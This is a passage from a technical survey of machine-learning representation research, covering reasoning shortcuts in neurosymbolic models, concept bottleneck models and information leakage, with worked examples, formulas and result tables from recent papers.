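Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and hidden-state predictions are both perfect, hₜ contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The argument resembles the no-collapse theorem of Yu and colleagues, with the next token as the auxiliary target. On the row of cells, the hidden state would have to distinguish cells 2, 3 and 4, even though they allow the same moves. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state, because a hidden state that stored the entire list of moves would also satisfy it.

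Teoh and colleagues tested the loss on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection. They compared it with ordinary next-token training and with multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several future tokens directly. The compression score is the share of cases in which the model continued identically after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. The effective dimension estimates how many directions the hidden states use.

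| Training | Legal next turn | Compression score | Effective dimension | Valid routes despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| NextLat | 100% | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Multi-token prediction did equally well on detours, so predicting further ahead seems to account for much of that gain. Only NextLat improved the compression score, but its 0.71 was still well below a perfect 1.

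The loss had a larger effect on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 33% with next-token training to 55% when NextLat predicted one hidden state ahead. Predicting eight steps ahead raised it to 59%, compared with 57% for multi-token prediction over the same distance. On ordinary text, the benefits were small. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-token prediction became slightly worse.

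### Structure can fade when the loss is gone

NextLat applies its extra loss throughout training. It would take less compute to teach a small network the intended structure, then use that network as the starting point for a larger one trained without the extra loss. A small experiment tested this on Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A small network learned its main task, evaluating positions and moves, while also learning to predict how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available in each of 16 sectors of the board.

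The experimenter copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one and set the output weights of the new parts in those layers to zero, so the layers initially produced the same output as the small network. The larger network was then trained only on the main task. Afterwards, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variance in the sector counts, compared with 28% for a large network trained from random weights.

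The difference was in the hoped-for direction, but it came from three runs per condition and had been shrinking throughout training. Some curves fitted to the decline eventually reached zero, and others did not. Even if the difference persisted, most of the structure the small network had learned was no longer linearly readable at that layer.

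## Networks with built-in rules: concepts that take on the wrong meaning

In a neurosymbolic model, a designer writes part of the computation by hand, and training can't change that part. A network maps an input to discrete concepts, such as the digits in two pictures, and fixed rules then compute the answer, such as the sum of the digits. The training data usually label only the answer, because labelling every concept takes a lot of work. Each concept has a name in the rules, but training on the answers alone doesn't force the network to use the concept as its name suggests.

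### Fixed rules after a trained network

Let x be the input, c = (c₁, …, c_k) the concepts and y the answer. The network outputs a probability p(c | x) for every combination of concepts. In a common design, which the programming language DeepProbLog uses, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all combinations c from which the rules derive y.

Suppose the network sees two pictures and gives the digits (1, 3) a probability of 0.9 and (1, 2) a probability of 0.1. The sum 4 then has probability 0.9 and the sum 3 has probability 0.1. If the correct sum is 4, training raises the total probability of all pairs that add up to 4. The loss is the same however that total is divided among pairs such as (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1).

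Other designs use the rules differently. The semantic loss, −log of the sum above, is an auxiliary loss that penalises an ordinary classifier when its concepts don't fit the answer. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

Following earlier work, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions. The model's answers reach the maximum possible likelihood on the training data, and yet

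p(c | x) ≠ p*(c | x),

where p* is the true distribution of the concepts. In the recoding argument, the output head could change to undo any relabelling of the representation. Here the head is fixed, so a relabelling survives only if the rules give the same answers with it.

### Three ways to read 1 + 3 = 4

Suppose the images show the digits 1 to 3, and the training data contain only two sums, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4. The network processes each image separately and must output 1, 2 or 3. Three assignments of values to images fit the data.

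| | Intended | All read as 2 | 1 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer for 1 + 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer for 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer for 1 + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Only these three readings fit both sums. Because 2 + 2 = 4, the image of 2 must have the value 2, and the images of 1 and 3 must then have the values 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. All three readings would score perfectly on a test set with the same two sums. They differ only on a new combination, such as 1 + 2.

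Adding 1 + 1 = 2 to the training data leaves only the intended reading. The image of 1 must now have the value 1, so the image of 3 must have the value 3.

The swap is only a recoding, so an engineer could repair it by renaming the outputs. Renaming can't repair a collapse, such as reading every image as 2.

### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a general count, which four of them first derived in 2023. Let g be a true combination of concepts, let β(g) be the answer that the rules derive from it, and let α be a map from true combinations to learned ones. The number of shortcuts is

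Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over all maps that the network can learn. The bracket is 1 if the map gives the right answer on all the training data and 0 otherwise, and the −1 excludes the intended map. In the digit example, the count is 3 − 1 = 2, and it falls to 0 when the example 1 + 1 = 2 is added to the training data. The count includes only deterministic shortcuts, in which each true combination of concepts always leads to the same learned combination. All the designs above have the same deterministic shortcuts, because they give the same answer whenever the concepts are certain.

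The number of shortcuts depends heavily on whether the network processes the images separately. If it processes both together, and training includes the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which all sum to 4, it can map each pair to any of the three, giving 3³ = 27 maps, 26 of which are shortcuts. Adding the example 1 + 1 = 2 to training doesn't remove any of them, because the network's output for (1, 1) no longer constrains its output for (1, 3). In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer and all of them occur in training, they multiply the number of maps by M^M.

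Marconato and colleagues present a theorem that a count of zero guarantees the right concepts if the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and training reaches the maximum likelihood on unlimited data. The theorem also requires that a model's answer become less certain when the model spreads probability over concepts that imply different answers. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, but logic tensor networks meet it only with suitable versions of "and" and "or".

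In most real tasks, the number of maps grows too fast for anyone to list them all. A tool called countrss turns the problem into counting the solutions of a logical formula and estimates the number before training.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The training labels specify only the correct action. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops every time it should.

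More data can't correct this error. Three of the four combinations of the two concepts mean "stop". Even if the training data contain all four combinations, the network can map each "stop" combination to any of the three, so 27 maps fit the data and 26 of them are shortcuts.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone combines the trained network with new rules. Suppose an ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would keep driving with a person in front of it. Even under the original rules, the car's explanations would be wrong, since they would give a red light as the reason for stopping on a street without one. Formal verification doesn't prevent these errors, because a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" applies only to what the network has learned to classify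 as a pedestrian.

In this case the designer can help by adding a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data include pedestrians crossing while the light is green, a network that recognises green lights can then no longer report those pedestrians as red lights. This doesn't work for addition, because the rule is already complete.

### Symmetries in the rules

Many shortcuts come from symmetries, relabellings of the concepts that leave the rules' answers unchanged. "Pedestrian or red light" has the same truth value when the two concepts are swapped. In Sudoku, a valid board stays valid if every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 1. The digits on a 4×4 board can be relabelled in 4! = 24 ways, so a network trained only to predict whether boards are valid has at least 23 shortcuts, however many boards it trains on.

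*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when the rules and the labelled answers allow only one reading of the concepts. It considers only readings that give each concept a different value, which excludes the case where every image is read as a 2. If swapping two values produces another reading that fits, there is a shortcut. Shortcuts can also exist when no such swap fits, so testing every pair of values is not enough to rule them out.

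For example, suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the answer is the second digit minus the first, modulo 3. Adding 1 to every digit, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0, leaves all differences the same, and so does adding 2. Swapping two digits changes some answers because it reverses the digits' cyclic order. Three readings of the digits, including the correct one, therefore fit even if training contains all nine pairs.

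Shortcuts also arise when the constraints split into unconnected groups. Suppose four images each have a different value from 0 to 3, the first and last add up to 3, and the middle two also add up to 3. Eight assignments of values satisfy these constraints, because the two pairs can trade values and each pair can be reversed. Fixing the second image at 1 reduces the eight assignments to two.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. It is easy to check whether a proposed second reading of the concepts fits the task, but no known method can always quickly rule out that one exists. For small enough tasks, they provide one algorithm that searches for every alternative reading and another that adds constraints until only the intended reading remains.

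### One reading left, and training still misses it

Removing every shortcut from the task doesn't ensure that training finds the right reading. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with MNIST-Half, a published task that works like the example with 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. It uses handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These fix the values of 0 and 1 but allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the right one.

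The table gives the percentage of digits each method classified correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP and MatLP (Takemura and Inoue's method) tie each network output to a specific statement in the rules.

| Method | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
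| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

About 41% of the test images show a 0 or a 1. The first-column scores for NeurASP and MatLP are therefore consistent with reading 0 and 1 correctly and 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly, as happens under both shortcuts. Both systems scored higher once the data ruled out the shortcuts.

The other three methods improved little or not at all, although no shortcuts were possible from the second column on. A score of 19.1% is about what a network would get by labelling every image as the same digit. These scores measure only the digits, so they don't show whether the networks had learned to give the right sums. If they hadn't, optimisation failed, and the result isn't a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

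A model can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by never asserting A. Takemura and Inoue replaced all labels for the digit 6 with the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". A network trained with the semantic loss always satisfied this rule because it never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, but it recognised none of the 6s. MatLP recognised 92% of them, and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 98%. DeepStochLog had scored 1% or less on MNIST-Half, so a method that avoids one kind of shortcut doesn't necessarily avoid the other.

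### What each remedy rules out

Designers can add information or change the training objective. The next table shows the main remedies applied to the original digit example, where the training data contains only 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4.

| Addition to training | All read as 2 | 1 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for images of 2 | still fits | still fits |
| Labels for images of 1 | ruled out | ruled out |
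| Reconstruction of the images | ruled out | still fits |
| Entropy term | discouraged | still fits |
| Second task: the product | ruled out | still fits |
| Second task: is the first digit smaller? | ruled out | ruled out |
| Prototypes for all three digits | ruled out | ruled out |

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts and add a loss that penalises the network when it gets them wrong. How much this helps depends on which concepts have labels. The sums already determine the value of 2, so labels for it add nothing, while labels for 1 also determine 3. If the network processes all objects together, it may learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. In the worst case, every combination would need a label.

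**Reconstruction** requires a decoder to redraw the images from the concepts alone. The decoder can't redraw a 1, a 2 and a 3 correctly if all three have the same concept value, so reconstruction rules out readings that give visibly different digits the same value. It doesn't rule out readings that swap values, because the decoder can learn to draw a 1 for the value 3. In a street scene, the decoder would have to redraw a whole photograph from a few concepts, which Marconato and colleagues consider impractical without additional information such as the outlines of objects.

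**Entropy terms** reward the network for using all concept values about equally often across a batch. A network that reads every input as 2 scores badly, but swapping 1 and 3 doesn't change the score when they are equally common. No one has proved that entropy terms reduce the number of shortcuts. They can also make the network predict some concepts too often when those concepts are rare, as pedestrians are in many driving videos.

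**Several tasks.** If one network has to supply the concepts for several tasks, its readings must fit all of them. How many shortcuts this rules out depends on the tasks. Multiplication rules out reading every digit as 2, because 2 × 2 is not 3, but it doesn't rule out the swap, because the order of the digits doesn't change their product. Deciding whether the first digit is smaller than the second rules out both shortcuts.

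For a training set with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), labels for the sum and the product don't rule out every unintended reading, although Marconato and colleagues conclude that they do. Exchanging 4 with 5 changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5. Their other suggestion, labels for the sum and for whether the first digit is larger, excludes this exchange but allows the reading 2→1, 3→4, 4→3, 5→6. All three tasks together leave only the intended reading, because the sum and product determine which two digits are present and the comparison determines their order.

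**Prototypes.** Andolfi and Giunchiglia label a few images of each concept and average their codes to get a prototype m_c for concept c. For a new image with code z, the network computes

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²),

where the sum runs over all the values c′ that the concept could take. An image of a 1 thus gets the value 1 if its code is closest to the prototype for 1. Training on the rules moves the codes, but it moves them relative to the prototypes, so similarity to the labelled images continues to influence every update.

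One labelled image per concept can provably rule out as many shortcuts as labels for every image of that concept. The proof assumes that the codes of all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is a strong assumption, because it excludes any network that puts some images of the digit 1 near one prototype and some near another.

### Digits, shapes and driving scenes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task whose training data contain only some pairs of digits. One remedy used labels for all images of 4 and 9. Prototypes used one labelled image of each of the ten digits. The table shows concept F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and false identifications.

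| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The entropy term and the labels each failed alone but worked well together for two of the three designs. This makes sense if the entropy term keeps the network from merging digits and the labels keep it from swapping them. Adding reconstruction to the combination helped little.

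Prototypes had an example for every digit, while the labels covered only two, but the examples alone don't explain the result. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies of them, DeepProbLog still reached a concept F1 of only 0.55.

Even with prototypes, scores fall when some concepts have no examples. On Kand-Logic, where the concepts are the shapes and colours of simple figures, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every concept had an example, 0.65 when one had none and 0.42 when two had none. Without prototypes it scored 0.25.

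The results were much weaker on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images in which the network predicts what the car may do and why. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so even this small gain is uncertain. Prototypes did reduce a measure of collapse, the merging of different concepts, from 0.82 to 0.35. Pedestrians and traffic lights vary far more in appearance than handwritten digits, so they are harder to represent with a few examples.

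In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) evaluated both concepts and answers. Their method, Soft-PNet, keeps a list of concept combinations that give the right answer, weights each by how well it matches the prototypes, and trains the network toward the weighted average. They compared it with prototypes plus the semantic loss, and with soft grounding, an older method that searches the valid combinations without any labelled images. All results are averages over ten runs.

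| Task | Method | Concepts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft grounding | 27% | 5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Prototypes and semantic loss | 85% | 74% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft-PNet | 96% | 93% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Soft grounding | 32% | 76% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Prototypes and semantic loss | 99% | 91% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 99% | 90% |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes and semantic loss | 91% | 84% |
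| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | 90% | 82% |

On Sudoku, where the network judges whether a board is valid, soft grounding classified 76% of the boards correctly but only 32% of the digits. Anyone who looked only at board accuracy would overestimate what the network had learned about digits. This is an imperfect example of a shortcut, because a network that had only relabelled the digits would have judged every board correctly.

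Soft grounding's answer scores on MNIST-EvenOdd are so low because the network trained on pairs of two even or two odd digits but was tested on pairs with one of each. Wrong readings that fit the training sums give wrong answers on these new pairs, as they do for 1 + 2 in the small example. Testing on new combinations is therefore an easy way to detect shortcuts without concept labels.

Prototypes with the semantic loss identified 85% of the digits here, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the wider spread to runs that fell into shortcuts, so one labelled image per digit doesn't always prevent shortcuts in practice.

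### Models that report which concepts are uncertain

When several readings fit and more labels are too expensive, a model can at least indicate the ambiguity. In the digit example, it should treat 1, 2 and 3 as possible labels for an image of a 1, but label an image of a 2 as a 2 with certainty. Neurosymbolic models trained in the usual way tend instead to settle on one reading with high confidence, even when it is wrong.

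Many of these models can't represent the ambiguity without lowering the probability of the correct answer, because they treat the concepts as independent of one another. Suppose the model gives each of the values 1, 2 and 3 a probability of ⅓ for both images in 1 + 3. Each of the nine pairs then has probability ⅑, and only three of them add up to 4, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 1 to ⅓. To keep it at 1 while still giving each value ⅓, the model has to give ⅓ to each of the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) and nothing to the rest, which makes the value of one image depend on the value of the other.

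A method called bears does this by training several networks, usually five to ten, with an extra loss that rewards them for interpreting the concepts differently. Each network still gives the right answers, so their average does too. They disagree about pedestrians and red lights, which the rules don't distinguish, and agree about concepts that the rules determine. Marconato and colleagues report that bears helped models flag unreliable concepts better than other standard ways of estimating uncertainty did. NeSyDM, a later method, trains one diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

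Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result from a single trained network by using the symmetries of the rules. Let G be the set of reversible relabellings that never change the answer. They replace the network's output with the average

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹c | x),

summed over every relabelling g in G. In the task with differences modulo 3, G contains the three rotations of the digits. A network that was certain of the pair (0, 1) would now give ⅓ each to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which all have the same difference. The answer stays the same, and the individual digits become uncertain. On digit tasks, the averaged network's confidence reflected its accuracy better than that of an ensemble trained to disagree.

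The averaging covers only shortcuts that relabelling can undo. Reading every image as 2 isn't reversible, so no relabelling in G corresponds to it. The swap of 1 and 3 isn't in G either, because it preserves the answers only for the sums in the training data and would turn 1 + 1 into 3 + 3. An ensemble can represent both shortcuts if its members learn them.

These methods show where labels would help most, though none of them corrects the meanings the network has learned. In experiments that Marconato and colleagues describe, shortcuts were corrected with fewer labels when people labelled the concepts with the least certain predictions under bears, rather than those with the least certain predictions under an ordinary model. For the car, that would mean labelling pedestrians and red lights before green lights.

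## Supervising named concepts, and the information that leaks through them

If every training example has a correct label for every concept, a network has far less room for reasoning shortcuts, because the labels specify what each concept means. The network can then also learn how to compute an answer from the concepts, instead of relying on fixed rules. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image networks this way, including one that grades the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. It predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and computes the grade from those predictions alone. A radiologist can read the predictions, correct a wrong one and see how the grade changes.

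### Three ways to train the two halves

Let g be the encoder, which predicts the concepts from an image x, and f the head, which predicts the answer from the concepts. With true concepts c and true answer y, the joint loss for one example is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The second term is the concept loss, an auxiliary loss with the most direct target possible. Each coordinate has to match a quantity that a person has named and labelled, so rotating or reordering the coordinates generally raises the loss. There are three ways to use it:

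- Joint training minimises the whole sum at once.
- Sequential training first fits the encoder to the concept labels, then freezes it and trains the head on the encoder's predictions.
- Independent training fits the encoder in the same way but trains the head on the true concepts. The head receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.

Koh and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour. The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

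| Training | X-ray grade: error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Concept loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The last row is an ordinary auxiliary loss, which trains the last layer to encode the concepts but doesn't require the answer to depend on them. It gave the lowest error on birds, though correcting a concept doesn't change the answer.

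Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts to their true values lowered the bottleneck models' error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, since its head had trained on true concepts. The bottleneck also made the bird models more robust to changes in background. When each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in testing, the jointly trained model got the species wrong 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the model without a concept loss.

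### When 0.9 and 0.8 both mean "yes"

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and its only concept is "has fur", which is true of every animal in the data. The head receives the concept as a score between 0 and 1, so the encoder can output 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs. Both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%, but the head can still tell the animals apart by treating anything above 0.85 as a cat. If it received only "yes" or "no", it would have to guess.

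The table shows the average logarithmic loss for equal numbers of cats and dogs. In the second row, the head computes the probability of a cat as sigmoid(100 × (score − 0.85)). In the third, it uses a slope of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.895.

| Score for cats | Score for dogs | Concept loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.164 | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.111 | 0.007 |

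With λ = 1, encoding the animal in the fur score cuts the total loss from 0.80 to 0.17. The designer would need a λ of about 12 to give the second row a higher total loss than the first, and about 120 to do the same for the third. In principle, the scores can always move closer together while the head becomes steeper, so no fixed λ prevents this encoding.

This is called leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information that the true concept does not. The fur score is an overloaded variable, like the position slot that also stored the battery level.

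Leakage makes human corrections unreliable. If a user correctly raises the fur score for a picture of a dog from 0.8 to 1, the head changes its answer from dog to cat, because the correction erases the information that identified the dog. Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this on the X-rays. When they trained a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

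### Predicting the answer from irrelevant concepts

Joint training rewards leakage directly, but leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the encoder never sees the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a head trained on the true values could only reach 50% accuracy. A head trained on the encoder's scores reached 69%.

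The scores were informative because they depend on how far an image is from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4", and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The "is a 4" score had a −0.72 correlation with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, the data came from three independent random numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model's two concepts were the signs of the first two numbers. If these signs agree, they determine the answer; otherwise, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A model that uses only the true concepts can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores also predicted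 the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, even though that number was independent of the first two.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add an unnamed coordinate where the model could store the missing concept, but it didn't reliably do so, and the coordinate sometimes held information about the named concepts instead. The other was to remove correlations between coordinates. This fails because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square. In a digit task with decorrelated coordinates, they could still predict each of three concepts from any coordinate.

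They suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If concept scores predict the answer much better than true yes-or-no labels do, the concepts are probably irrelevant to the task or need refining.

### What hard concepts cost

The head can't distinguish a predicted probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8 if it only receives "yes" or "no". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained the head on true yes-or-no labels. For a new image, their model draws many sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers.

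These hard concepts lower accuracy for two reasons. The named concepts may not contain everything needed for the answer, and an ordinary encoder treats the concepts as independent, as many neurosymbolic models do. If it gives fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the draws have both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already drawn:

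p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) × …

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. The table shows the results on the bird photographs.

| Model | Correct species | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, sequential training | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
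| Hard concepts | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With λ = 0.01, the model predicted the right species 82% of the time but almost never got every concept right. Models using hard concepts were 3.2 points less accurate than the best model that used scores, and predicting the hard concepts in sequence reduced the gap to 1 point. The high concept accuracy in the last row may be partly due to the dataset, in which all birds of a species have the same concept labels. A model that recognises the species can therefore fill in the whole list.

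Corrections improved the hard models but quickly made the sequential and joint models that used scores worse. The hard models need more computing time, though. Based on the reported times, training on birds took about 4.6 hours when concepts were predicted one after another, and under an hour with scores.

For tasks where concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues added unnamed yes-or-no channels, 100 of them for the birds. When they withheld some of the named concepts, the extra channels recovered the accuracy that a model using scores gets through leakage, and corrections still worked. A user who wants a complete explanation can average out the unnamed channels and give up the extra accuracy. To show how much a model depends on them, the researchers estimate

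C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. C is 1 if the named concepts contain everything in the image that helps to predict the answer. On hospital records, where the networks are small, sequential prediction and the extra channels together raised the time per pass through the data from 24 to 309 seconds.

Even hard (yes-or-no) concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless ones can together capture a surprising amount about an image. Twenty can distinguish about a million patterns.

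### Measuring leakage

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for these models, uses a measure called concept-to-label leakage. For concept i, with predicted score ĉᵢ and true value cᵢ, it is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "has fur" reveals nothing about the animal and the leaky score reveals all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

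*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the leakage score, averaged over concepts, for four designs, each trained once. The score was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.10 for CEM and 0.11 for ProbCBM, which are both more elaborate, and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the answer depends on the concepts.

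The measure also considers one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals. Suppose every animal has both fur and a tail. Cats get the scores (0.9, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.9) equally often, and dogs get (0.9, 0.9) or (0.8, 0.8) equally often. Neither score alone helps distinguish cats from dogs, so the measured leakage is zero, but the two scores together identify the animal perfectly.

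A score from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) would catch this case. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. It then adds concepts one at a time, starting with the weakest, and at each step compares how well their learned and true values predict the answer. The score is the average of the gaps in favour of the learned values.

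All such measures must be estimated from data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

### Leakage that leaves corrections intact

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. What matters is where the extra information goes. He proposes an additional loss,

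L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y),

which is the task loss after all the named concepts have their true values. In the example with cats and dogs, this sets every fur score to 1 and erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to store the animal's identity somewhere that corrections don't overwrite, and the head has to read it from there. Setting the fur score to 1 is then harmless.

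Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed channels. The model identified 73.3% of the species, while an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two predicted the named concepts almost equally well. The first model also improved when he corrected its concepts, whereas a similar model trained without the extra loss barely changed.

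He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the non-leaky one, close to the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that corrections can still work despite leakage. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, since the 26-point advantage comes from information that the named concepts don't capture. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than one from a model that is usually wrong. He also sets aside the concern that leaked information may include spurious cues, because he considers such cues a general problem of neural networks.

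### Anchoring a few concepts with few labels

Concept bottlenecks normally need a label for every concept in every example. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead fix the location of one or two concepts and let training arrange the rest. Their test case is a tiny autoencoder that compresses colours into a code z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. For examples labelled "red", they add the loss

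1 − z · v,

where v is a direction chosen in advance, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss is zero when the code points exactly along v. A second loss, applied to all colours, stops the codes from bunching together. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples had the label "red", and the labels were noisy. In an earlier version, described in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, even pure red received its label only about half the time.

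Since the designers know that red is encoded along v, they can remove it without searching for it. Subtracting each code's component along v raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the decoder outputs mid-grey, and left lime, purple and grey unchanged.

Permanently deleting the first dimension was less selective because it also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, which relied on the same dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by adding losses that push all colours away from red's direction, while the anchor loss pulls the labelled reds back. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

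These figures come from models chosen from 60 training runs for their selectivity, and the selectivity of deletion varied considerably between runs. The networks had at most two small hidden layers on each side, and colour has an unusually simple structure. The researchers haven't tried the method on transformers, where a concept might bypass the anchored layer through residual connections.

### Language models with a concept layer

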